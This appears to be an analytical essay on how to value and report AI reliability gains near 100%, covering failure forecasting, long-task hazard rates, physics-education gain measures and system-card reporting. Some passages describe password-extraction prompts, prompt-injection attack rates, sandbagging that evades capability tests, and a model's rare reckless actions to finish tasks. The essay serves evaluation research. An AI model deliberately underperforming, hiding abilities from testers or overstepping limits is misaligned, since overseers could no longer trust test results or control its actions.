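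The forecast can be far too low when a rare kind of prompt is much more dangerous than the rest. Schwarzer and Niekum constructed an example in which a program had to cross a small grid without stepping on traps. About 1.5 layouts in 1,000 were full of traps. The test sample contained 0.15 of these layouts on average, so about 86% of samples had none. The deployment contained about three on average, so about 95% of deployments had at least one. As a result, the line was usually based only on easy layouts, and the worst failure came from a kind of layout that was not in the test.

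They built a similar case with a small language model instructed to keep a password secret. A few prompts in the deployment were unusually likely to extract it. In one illustrative run, the forecast chance that the most effective prompt would reveal the password was 35%, but the true chance was 93%.

Schwarzer and Niekum then trained the model to make its failures easier to forecast. In the illustrative run, the forecast of 97.8% was close to the true 98.3%, but the model became more likely to reveal the password. Their main version, which blocks training changes that would increase the risk, reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made the worst leak far less likely. The model and task were very small, and the researchers designed the rare prompts themselves, so it is unclear how well this would work on failures that arise naturally in a large model.

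Fitting a different curve or using more than ten scores would not have corrected the original forecast, because the sample contained no information about the dangerous kind of prompt. Testers have to find such prompts another way, such as by red-teaming or monitoring real use, and then estimate how often users will send them.

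## What is a small gain near the limit worth in use?

The value of a lower failure rate depends on what people do with the outputs. When someone asks a chatbot unrelated questions, one wrong answer doesn't affect the others. But one mistake by an agent may ruin a long task, and an attacker who can make thousands of attempts may need only one failure.

### Separate uses

When a failure in one use does not affect the others, expected harm is a simple product:

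expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × average harm per failure

Angell and colleagues point out that developers now deploy models to hundreds of millions of users. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures a day, yet a tester who tried 10,000 prompts would have only a 1% chance of seeing one.

| Change in failure rate | Failures per day at a billion queries | Failures prevented per day |
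|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.1% | 10 million to 1 million | 9 million |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 1 million to 100,000 | 900,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.001% | 100,000 to 10,000 | 90,000 |

Each of these tenfold cuts in the failure rate adds a nine to the success rate but prevents only a tenth as many failures as the cut before it. If every failure does the same harm, percentage points are the right unit for measuring the benefit. A late cut can still be worth making when each failure does serious harm, since preventing 90,000 wrong drug doses a day would justify a lot of work.

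People may also use a system more when it fails less often. If they use it ten times as much after a tenfold cut in the failure rate, the total number of failures stays the same. Each use is safer and people get far more good answers, but a regulator who counts accidents would see no improvement.

The product is also correct only if the failure rate in use falls along with the rate in the test. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a Stanford study compared five measures of reliability across more than 500 image-classification models. Almost every change to training that the researchers tried improved only one of the measures. The result may not hold for other kinds of model, but it is a reason to check that a gain on a benchmark also appears in the intended use.

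### Chains of steps

Suppose a task has n steps, any mistake ruins it, and each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others. The chance of completing the task is pⁿ. The longest task the system completes half the time has ln 0.5 / ln p steps.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 13% | practically 0% | 34 steps |
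| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

When per-step accuracy is near 100%, the length of chain a system can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by the per-step failure rate, so halving the failure rate doubles the length. A rise from 50% to 51% per step only extends it from 1 step to 1.03. Relative error reduction and the number of nines are therefore much better guides than percentage points to how long a chain a system can complete. But the value of a gain still depends on the task. Going from 98% to 99% per step has almost no value for a 1,000-step task, because the system will almost certainly fail either way.

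*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that benchmarks of short tasks understate progress. Employers often pay people for their time, so the length of the tasks a model can complete may be a better guide to its economic value than its accuracy on a single step.

Their experiment removed the need for knowledge or planning. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common five-letter words. They then named words, and the model had to look up the numbers and keep a running total. One test measured how many words a model could add up in a single request with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every step was equally reliable, GPT-5 succeeded on about 99.99% of steps and Claude 4 Sonnet on about 99.95%. A gap of 0.04 percentage points per step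 would then account for a fivefold difference in the number of words a model could add up.

In practice, the steps were not equally reliable. When Sinha and colleagues gave models one word at a time and did not let them reason before answering, most models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation history, models made more mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but the Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not.

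The formula pⁿ underestimates the chance of finishing a task when something catches mistakes along the way. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves, by having several model calls vote on each move. Suppose that each answer is right 99% of the time and that errors are independent. Two or more of three answers are then wrong only about 0.03% of the time, so with a majority vote, the length of task that can be completed half the time rises from 69 steps to about 2,300. Voting helps much less if the calls tend to make the same mistake, and a few moves in the puzzle did take many more votes than the rest.

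### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. METR measures their length by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of human working time does not depend on how far it has got. The 50% length then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

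success rate = 0.5^(task length / half-life)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord checked this against METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks of 59 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% success rate at 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15, which is reasonably close given the noise in the data. The lengths for higher success rates are much shorter:

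| Required success rate | Longest task, as a share of the half-life | With a one-hour half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 19 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/69 | 52 seconds |
| 99.9% | about 1/693 | 5 seconds |

METR had then measured that the length of tasks agents could complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, each extra nine of reliability on a task of a given length, such as going from 90% to 99%, would take about two more years. An agent that succeeds at a day-long task half the time could therefore be years away from doing it dependably.

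Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The Weibull curve, a more flexible formula, has a shape parameter that equals 1 when the hazard is constant and is lower when the hazard falls over time. When the curve was fitted to METR's data, the parameter was below 1 for every model, at around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With a shape of 0.6, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about three seconds, compared with 52 seconds under a constant hazard. But METR's own curve fits slightly better, and its 99% length is about 20 times the Weibull's. Ord concluded that these lengths are "deeply uncertain", although much useful work requires 99% reliability.

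A falling hazard in such data may come from mixing tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent never fails at half of its tasks and has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of the others. It fails 25% of all tasks in the first hour, 17% of the surviving tasks in the second, and 10% in the third. The rate falls because easy tasks make up a growing share of the survivors, even though the hazard within each task stays the same. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's cannot show that the hazard falls within a task, however precise the measurements are.

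Zhao also tested whether the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Qwen3-8B worked through 100 chains of arithmetic eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. The same effect appeared in three further experiments, one of them on another model. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to cause most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half on the other model.

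If the hazard were constant, the results on the 24-step tasks imply that at least 76% of runs should have got all 48 steps right. Zhao's figures imply that at most 22% did. When Zhao asked for the last 24 steps as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, the error rate returned to about the level of the short task. Zhao tested one kind of arithmetic on two fairly small models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. But the results show that reliability measured on short tasks can badly overstate performance on long ones.

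*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* suggests that longer tasks in METR's data are harder, which explains the data about as well as assuming they simply contain more steps. If this is right, splitting a long job into short pieces may not make it much easier, since the pieces could be as hard as the whole. Estimated reliability also depends heavily on the choice of curve, so a buyer who needs 99% reliability on four-hour jobs should test four-hour jobs.

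### Attackers who keep trying

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 20 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 99.996% | practically 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 63% |

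With each tenfold cut in q, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. An attacker who has automated the attack may need only a little more computing time to make them. But if the developer blocks an account after 20 suspicious requests, cutting q from 1% to 0.1% reduces the attacker's chance of success from 18% to 2%. Extra reliability is worth more when the developer also limits the number of attempts.

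Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a benchmark for prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. The protection this gives in practice depends on how many such attacks the agent encounters.

Real attempts are not independent. If a model always refuses a certain wording, repeating that wording a thousand times achieves nothing. But attackers can change the wording, and if one rewording succeeded 20% of the time, an attacker who found it would have a 59% chance of success within four attempts.

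Some harms do most of their damage the first time. Once a model has leaked a password, for example, leaking it again does little extra damage. Suppose that a million requests each have some chance of causing the leak. Cutting that chance from 0.1% to 0.01% is worth almost nothing, because at least one leak is practically certain either way. Cutting it from one in a million to one in ten million lowers the chance of any leak from 63% to 9.5%. For this kind of harm, later tenfold reductions in the failure rate are worth much more than early ones, which is the opposite of the pattern for separate uses.

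### When extra reliability adds little

Some uses need only a few successes. If a program proposes mathematical proofs and a computer can check them quickly, failed proofs matter little. With 100 independent attempts at a problem, raising the success rate per attempt from 1% to 2% raises the chance of finding a proof from 63% to 87%. Raising the success rate from 98% to 99% only reduces the average number of attempts needed from 1.02 to 1.01.

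Extra reliability also adds little when someone checks every output. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, note that programming assistants became popular despite their errors because a person reviews the code. They argue that an agent with unpredictable failures on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

A gain can become valuable again when it makes checking unnecessary. Suppose that checking an output takes five minutes and catches every error, that redoing a bad output takes 30 minutes, and that an error nobody catches costs ten hours of work:

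| Failure rate | Average cost with checking | Average cost without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 1% | 5.3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 0.1% | 5.03 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| 0.01% | 5.003 minutes | 0.06 minutes |

Checking is worthwhile when the failure rate is above about 0.9%. A fall from 2% to 1% saves only 0.3 minutes per output because the user still has to check. A fall from 1% to 0.1% saves 4.7 minutes because the user can stop checking, and a further fall to 0.01% saves only about half a minute. If an uncaught error wasted 1,000 hours instead of ten, checking would be worthwhile until the failure rate fell below about 0.008%.

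It also matters whether users can predict the failures. Suppose one agent always fails on the same tenth of tasks, while another fails on every task a tenth of the time. Both score 90%. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but would have to check all of the second agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task from two benchmarks and found that even recent models often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on another. Overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, though accuracy had risen a lot.

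A gain can also have little practical value if the system still falls short of a required standard or depends on something less reliable. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, so they would not approve a system whose rate remained far above that, however much it had improved. If an agent relies on a payment service that fails 1% of the time, cutting the agent's own failure rate from 0.1% to 0.01% raises the share of completed payments only from 98.90% to 98.99%.

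### The severity of the failures that remain

A failure rate can fall much faster than the harm the failures cause. Suppose that in a million uses, a system makes 90 minor mistakes that cost $10 each and 10 serious ones that cost $10,000 each. If an update removes all the minor mistakes, the failure rate falls by 90%, but the total cost falls only from $100,900 to $100,000, or about 1%.

This could easily happen, because frequent failures are the easiest for developers to find and fix. On average, a test with 100,000 trials would turn up about nine of the minor mistakes and one of the serious ones. The developer would have several minor mistakes to work from but might not see a serious one at all.

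Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the result from one. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. They report this score separately because an overall average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. But their scale makes a high-severity violation only four times as bad as a low-severity one. If deleting a company's database is a thousand times as bad as a small billing error, the score can improve while the expected harm grows.

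Failures may also become more harmful because people trust a reliable system with more. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, but also as more capable and used more autonomously than any before it. It rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, staff used the model more broadly and interacted with it less often because it was reliable. Its rare failures sometimes involved reckless measures to complete a difficult task. Anthropic's rating is a judgement, not a measured harm rate, so it can't show how much of the added risk came from greater autonomy and how much from greater capability.

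The remaining failures can also become milder. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to help as much as it safely could, with larger penalties for more harmful answers. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an AI grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for the earlier model o3. If both models had given the same number of unsafe answers, their failure rates would have been equal, but GPT-5 would have had about two thirds fewer of these more serious failures.

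GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides this training, so Yuan and colleagues also compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 13% of the answers from the model trained to refuse as unsafe or borderline unsafe, compared with 10% for the model trained with the new method. That share was about 23% lower with the new method, and the share of clearly unsafe answers was 33% lower. Harm probably fell proportionally more than the failure rate, though the reviewers judged how dangerous the answers looked rather than what anyone did with them.

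## Should gains near the limit be discounted?

If a developer announces that its model has gone from 98% to 99% on a well-known benchmark, some readers will dismiss the gain as too small to matter. Others will point out that the model now fails half as often, and a few will ask what the developer wants them to conclude from the figure. There are good arguments for each reaction.

### Three positions

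The case for discounting is strongest when someone has to choose between systems. Akhtar and colleagues observe that once the top scores converge, benchmarks offer "limited guidance for model comparison or selection", so a buyer who switches models over one point may well be acting on noise. A developer can also gain a point by fitting the test, without improving the model at anything else. In the Stanford study of image classifiers, most changes to training improved only one of five measures of reliability, which gives this worry some support. CSET also warns that qualities nobody measured may not improve at all.

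The study didn't focus on scores near the ceiling, however, so it is a reason to be careful about any gain on a single measure, large or small. It also found an important exception in models that had already trained on other data, which did better on the other four measures but were slightly less accurate on familiar images. A gain from a broad improvement like this deserves more credit than one from tuning to a test, but nobody can tell the two apart by size.

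The blog post *Benchmarks are saturated!!* argues for giving gains near the limit full credit because "Saturation is not completion". A system at 96% still fails one task in 25, and an agent's small errors can add up over a long job. The post also says that researchers value work that moves a benchmark a lot. If reviewers dismiss every small gain, few people will bother with the failures that remain. Gains near the ceiling already look small in percentage points, so discounting them further penalises them twice.

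A fix benefits users equally whether it took an afternoon or a year. Some people would give gains near the limit extra credit because the last failures are often hard to remove, but that difficulty is a reason to admire the engineers, not to value the gains more.

The remaining position is to have no general rule and to decide how much to discount a gain based on the claim it is meant to support, because no single discount is right for every claim. Suppose a model's score on a medical test rises from 490 to 495 out of 500. This is good evidence that the new model knows the material on the test, weak evidence that it is better than the old model, and almost no evidence that it can safely work without a doctor.

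*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, applies similar reasoning to risk. It measures a model's knowledge, its resistance to harmful requests, and how harmful its answers are when it does respond. Measuring knowledge alone overstates the risk, because a model may refuse to share dangerous information. But a model that refuses most requests may give useful help on the few it answers, so counting only refusals understates the risk. *FUSE* keeps the three results separate because they are in different units and can't be meaningfully added.

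One objection to judging case by case is that a developer can pick whichever claim makes its result look best. Stating the claim before running the test removes much of that freedom. If developers do this, case-by-case judgement seems better than either fixed rule, because each rule gives plainly wrong answers in some common situations.

### Ranking developers by improvement

Suppose two developers each test an old and a new model on 1,000 harmful requests:

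| | Harmful responses before | After | Cut in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 200 | 100 | 10 | 50% |
| Developer B | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 67% |

A ranking by percentage-point reduction puts A far ahead, but B could not have won, because even a perfect new model would have cut its rate by only 0.3 points. Similarly, a developer whose harm rate is already 1% cannot cut it by ten points. Such a ranking favours developers who started with high harm rates, and a developer could even improve its position by releasing a careless first version.

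A ranking by relative reduction puts B ahead because of a difference of two trials. If B's two models were equally safe, their four failures would still split at least this unevenly about 62% of the time, so there is almost no evidence for a headline that B had made "the biggest safety improvement". A's improvement is far too large to be luck.

A customer should care about the current harm rates, so neither ranking is much use to them. A's new model still responds harmfully 100 times as often as B's (10% against 0.1%). Improvement matters for other questions, such as which developer's methods others should copy.

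Relative reductions also cause trouble when developers release updates at different intervals. McGowen and Davis (2014), in *Individual gain and engagement with mathematical understanding*, give the rule for combining two successive reductions, r₁ and r₂:

combined reduction = r₁ + r₂ − r₁ × r₂

Two successive updates that each halve the failures reduce them by 75% in total. Adding the two 50% reductions would wrongly give 100%. Reductions in percentage points, however, can be added.

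### Normalised gain in physics teaching

Physics teachers have argued about a very similar problem since the 1990s. They test students before and after a course, and a class that starts at 70% can gain at most 30 points. Richard Hake, in *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods* (1998), proposed dividing each class's gain by the most it could have gained:

normalised gain = (after − before) / (100 − before)

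This is the same as relative error reduction. *Dynamic Models of Learning and Education Measurement* (2007) shows this in one line. With x as the share of right answers before the course and y as the share afterwards, the share of errors corrected is

[(1 − x) − (1 − y)] / (1 − x) = (y − x) / (1 − x)

Hake collected results from 62 introductory mechanics courses with 6,542 students. The 14 courses that relied on traditional lectures had an average normalised gain of 0.23, and the 48 that had students discuss and work through ideas in class averaged 0.48. Normalised gain also had almost no correlation with a class's starting score, unlike the alternatives:

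| Measure | Correlation with starting score |
|---|---|
| Final score | +0.55 |
| Gain in points | −0.49 |
| Normalised gain | +0.02 |

This was good evidence for normalised gain as a way to compare classes. Final scores favoured classes that started high, and gains in points favoured classes that started low. But Hake had asked teachers to send in their results and he acknowledged that this tends to attract courses with high gains.

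Later data were less favourable to normalised gain. In 2005, Coletta and Phillips found a positive correlation between starting scores and normalised gains across 38 interactive classes. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016), Nissen, Talbot and colleagues used results from 4,551 students on 89 science and mathematics courses. Cohen's d divides a class's gain in points by the standard deviation of its scores, so the formula does not include the maximum score. The correlation with starting scores was 0.43 for normalised gain and −0.11 for Cohen's d, and the latter was not statistically significant.

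In Nissen and colleagues' comparison of men and women in 43 courses, the choice of measure changed the conclusions about equality. Men had higher starting scores in 41 of the courses. They improved more than women in 33 courses by normalised gain, but in only 22 by Cohen's d. Nissen and colleagues concluded that normalised gain is biased in favour of groups that start with high scores.

Their results show that the two measures disagree, but not which one is right, because nobody knows how much the students really learned. Coletta and Steinert defended normalised gain in 2020 on roughly these grounds. Students who reason well may both start with higher scores and learn more from the same course, so the correlation between normalised gain and starting scores may reflect a real difference in learning. Coletta and Steinert recommended keeping normalised gain but considering it alongside a separate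 measure of students' ability. *Normalized gain* (McKagan, Sayre and Madsen, 2016) also cites a later meta-analysis that found no correlation between normalised gain and starting scores in published results.

Christman, Miller and Stewart (2024), in *Beyond normalized gain*, applied both normalised gain and Cohen's d to data from 4,409 students who took one university's mechanics course over nine years. Students in spring classes arrived better prepared than those in autumn classes and had higher gains on both measures, so switching from one measure to the other would not have solved the problem. Christman and colleagues propose plotting final scores against starting scores and publishing the whole curve, so that readers can compare students who started at the same level.

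AI developers could similarly apply a safety method to many models and plot each model's failure rate afterwards against its rate before. Readers could then compare two methods at the same starting rate, without having to decide whether a fall from 20% to 10% is larger than a fall from 1% to 0.4%.

### Luck in the starting score

McGowen and Davis calculated a normalised gain for each of 155 trainee primary teachers. Trainees with high starting scores tended to have lower gains, but 30 trainees had both above-average starting scores and above-average gains. This contradicts many teachers' belief that students who start with high scores must gain less.

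Some of that tendency may come from luck. Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues (2024), in *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used*, showed that measurement error can make individual gains seem to depend on the starting score when the true rate of learning does not. The same thing can happen to an AI system near the ceiling. Suppose an update really does halve a system's expected failures, from 10 to 5 on a test of 500 items:

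| Failures recorded before the update | Expected failures after | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (a lucky first test) | 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 14 (an unlucky first test) | 5 | 64% |

Counts of 6 and 14 would both be normal for this system. So a developer who publishes only its most impressive reductions will tend to publish those that followed an unlucky first test. Repeating the first test before making the comparison would remove much of this effect.

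### What counts as a fair comparison?

Suppose one group of students starts at 40% and another at 60%, and both have a normalised gain of 0.5. The first group finishes at 70% and the second at 80%. Each has closed half of its gap to full marks, but the first group gained 30 points and the second 20, so the difference between them shrank from 20 points to 10.

Zu (2026), in *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial-Achievement Spectrum*, warns against treating equal normalised gains as proof of equity, because equity depends on the criterion someone adopts. Zu also points out that a class average doesn't show who improved. Two classes may have the same normalised gain even though the improvement in one came mostly from the weakest students. Similarly, if an AI system's failures halve overall, they may have halved for every kind of request, or nearly disappeared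 for requests in English and stayed the same for requests in other languages.

### The Rasch alternative

The Rasch model, which puts ability on a log-odds scale, gives a different comparison between weak and strong starters. Ene and Ackerson (2015), in *Assessing Learning in Small Sized Physics Courses*, used it for a course on semiconductors in which the average student gained 0.8 in log-odds. A gain of that size multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. They then imagined two classes that made this gain from 20% and from 43%. The table corrects a slip in their arithmetic, which put the first class's final score at 26%, and adds two higher starting scores:

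| Before | After | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 16 | 0.20 |
| 43% | 63% | 20 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 95.2% | 5.2 | 0.52 |
| 98% | 99.1% | 1.1 | 0.55 |

If the Rasch model is right, all four classes improved equally, and normalised gain makes the classes that started higher look as if they improved more, which is the bias Nissen and colleagues described. Most of this bias disappears near the ceiling, where normalised gain levels off at about 0.55. For two AI systems that both start above 90%, relative error reduction and log-odds give nearly the same comparison. They disagree much more when one system starts at 20% and the other at 98%.

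The choice of measure can matter more than studies of real students suggest. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017) compared normalised gains with gains in log-odds for 3,205 astronomy students. For class averages, the correlation was 0.99, but all but one of the 29 classes started with an average of between 5 and 8 points on a 26-point test, so there was little variation in starting scores to make the measures diverge. Individual students with the same normalised gain could differ by about 1 in their log-odds gain. On one of the test's questions, a difference of that size raised the chance of a right answer from 55% to 85%.

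Aliyev, Backhaus and colleagues, in *Comparing the Weighted Gain Score and a Rasch-Based Approach* (2026), tested a simpler formula on 170 medical students. It multiplies the gain in points by the starting score and divides by a constant, usually 50. The results had a correlation of 0.93 with Rasch gains, so the formula seems a reasonable substitute for students like these. It would be a poor substitute near the ceiling, because it counts a rise from 98% to 99% as only about twice as large as a rise from 50% to 51%. Measured in log-odds, the first rise is about 18 times as large as the second.

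Hake's physics classes started with average scores between 18% and 71%, so his near-zero correlation also doesn't establish that normalised gain compares systems fairly at 98%. It does show that gains in points can be seriously misleading well before scores reach the maximum.

### Dangerous abilities and harm rates

Someone who discounts a real gain will underrate a good product when the benchmark measures a useful skill, and will underestimate a model's danger when the benchmark measures a dangerous ability.

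A model that scores 100% on a hacking test can do at least what the test requires, but the score doesn't show how much more it can do. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it a commonplace that tests "bound capability from below only". Saturation means that the test can no longer measure further growth in the ability, so it is not a reason for a regulator to dismiss a rise from 98% to 100%. Two models that tie on a hacking test could be far apart on harder targets, as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were on ARC-AGI-3 after tying on ARC-AGI-1. The sensible response is to find a harder test and meanwhile to assume that the ability may be well above what the old one required.

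This reasoning assumes that the score reflects the model's ability. If the answers leaked into its training data, the model might pass the test without being able to attack anything new. Assessors can check for this with fresh tasks, which is better than discounting the score by an arbitrary amount.

Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities also deserve suspicion. A model may do badly because testers didn't find the right way to prompt it, or because it is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that if sandbagging is possible, test results are only lower bounds on a model's ability, not trustworthy evidence that it lacks the ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that current tests can't establish that a model is free of a particular dangerous ability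 or tendency. Mahran proves that no test of behaviour can detect a model that imitates a weaker one exactly. In practice, the imitation may well be inexact, which would give testers some chance of noticing it.

Harm rates need the opposite correction. A count of zero harmful responses gives only an upper bound on the harm rate, so anyone who takes a fall to zero at face value will overstate the model's safety. Kaur argues that for the rarest harms, even the longest feasible test would reveal very little.

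| Result | What it supports | Mistake that makes the model look too safe |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on a test of a dangerous ability | The model can do at least these tasks | Discounting the last few points |
| No harmful responses in n trials | The harm rate on such trials is probably below about 3/n | Treating the rate as zero |

Applying the same discount to all gains near the limit would therefore help avoid underestimating harm rates but risk underestimating dangerous abilities. Underestimating both would multiply the errors. If the true chance that a model could carry out an attack were twice the estimate, and the true chance that it would agree to try were three times the estimate, the risk would be six times as large as estimated.

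### Doubtful gains and unimportant gains

People discount gains near the limit for two reasons that are easy to confuse. They may doubt that the gain is real, or they may think that a real gain of that size isn't worth much. A simple formula keeps these apart for uses in which failures are independent:

benefit = true fall in failure rate × number of uses × average cost of a failure

Doubts about the measurement affect the estimate of the true fall. Low importance usually comes from the number of uses or the cost of a failure. Suppose that two products both report a fall in errors from 2% to 1%:

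| | Medication checker | Film recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 500 items, some possibly leaked | 500,000 new items |
| Best estimate of the true fall | 0.4 points | 1 point |
| Average cost of an error | $1,000 | $1 |
| Benefit per million uses | $4 million | $10,000 |

A blanket discount of 50% would credit the checker and the recommender with half a point each. As an adjustment for doubt, this gives slightly too much credit to the checker, whose gain is doubtful, and halves the recommender's gain, which is not in doubt. The discount is no better as an adjustment for low value. The checker's errors are serious, so its gain is valuable, while the recommender's errors matter so little that halving their importance is far too small a correction.

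More testing could remove the doubt about the checker's gain, but it would not make the recommender's gain more valuable. If the checker's developer ran a larger test with new items and confirmed the full one-point fall, the estimated benefit would rise to $10 million.

The phrase "half credit" is ambiguous because a gain can be halved in points or in nines. For a gain from 99% to 99.9%, halving it in points gives 99.45%, or 5.5 failures per thousand tasks, while halving it in nines gives 99.68%, or 3.2 failures per thousand.

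A reader who knows nothing about a test can reasonably suspect that a one-point gain near the ceiling is partly due to luck or overfitting, especially if the developer chose which result to announce. But learning more about the test can move the estimate up or down. For example, if some of the answer keys are wrong, a small gain in score can reflect a much larger proportional fall in real failures, and discounting the gain would move the estimate in the wrong direction.

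## How are such results reported, and what should a report state?

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes how it tested the model and what it found. Buyers and regulators depend on these cards because few of them can repeat the tests. The cards from 2026 contain dozens of rates within a percentage point or two of 0% or 100%, and some cards give readers much more help than others in judging those rates.

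### Rates that move between cards

Anthropic reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly to 99.64% of harmful requests, and in September that Claude Fable 5.1 did so for 94.67%. The rate of harmful responses was nearly 15 times as high in the second system card as in the first (5.33% against 0.36%). This ratio doesn't show that the newer model was 15 times as harmful, because Anthropic updates the test between cards and warns that results shift when it does.

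A comparison within the September card is safer. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34% there. The newer model, Fable 5.1, scored lower by well more than the stated margins, so it really did worse on this test. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. Anthropic adds that its grading is deliberately strict and that many flagged answers discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. With the consumer site's standing instructions, Fable 5.1's harm rate was only 0.47%.

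The consumer-site results contain a puzzle. The July and September cards both list harmless response rates for three of the same models, which convert to these harm rates:

| Model | Harmful responses per 1,000, July card | Harmful responses per 1,000, September card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.9 | 4.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not yet released | 4.7 |

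Fable 5's successor gave 68% fewer harmful responses than Fable 5 according to the July figure for Fable 5, but no fewer according to the September figure. A change to the test or the site's instructions, or a corrected error, could explain the new number, but readers can't tell which from the general note about routine updates. They could if the report gave a version number for the test and a line explaining any revised result.

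OpenAI follows a better practice in its card for GPT-6 Astra, which opens with a dated change log. In one entry, the company reports that it revised the model's scores on a health benchmark after finding a misconfiguration.

### Margins and missing counts

Anthropic prints a margin of error beside most of its rates, but usually not beside perfect ones. On single child-safety requests, for example, it lists Claude Sonnet 5 at 99.95%, plus or minus 0.05 points, and Opus 5 at 100.00% with no margin. A reader could take the 100.00% to be exact. The margin is probably missing because the textbook formula gives a perfect score an interval of zero width.

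The intervals in other cells also appear to come from this formula. Opus 5's rate of mistaken refusals on questions about disordered eating is 0.01%, plus or minus 0.02 points, so the interval includes negative rates. Its score in long child-safety conversations on the consumer site is 99%, plus or minus 2 points, so the interval reaches 101%.

The margins may also be too narrow. Opus 4.6's margin of 0.05 points would require tens of thousands of independent responses, but Anthropic had about 6,000 handwritten prompts, which it ran in seven languages. If a model that mishandles a request in French tends to mishandle it in Korean too, those responses are not independent.

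Reporting counts solves several of these problems, as the July card shows. For one election test, Anthropic says it used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. Fable 5's score of 99.33% on the harmful prompts therefore means two failures, and Opus 5's score of 100% supports an upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate. A difference of two failures is weak evidence that the models differ. The table puts the best score in bold, with a warning that this ignores the margin of error.

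Opus 5 refused 0.17% of the harmless election prompts. With 300 prompts, that would be half a refusal, but Anthropic combined runs with and without extended reasoning, so the figure is presumably one refusal in 600 responses.

The card reports its prompt injection results even better. In a web browsing test, attackers had ten tries in each of 129 environments. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and one succeeded against Opus 4.8. Because the card prints "0/129", a reader can calculate that attackers would probably succeed within ten tries in fewer than 2.3% of such environments. In a computer use test, the attack success rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when Anthropic added a safeguard. The company explains that this was one extra success in 2,800 attempts and calls it indistinguishable from noise.

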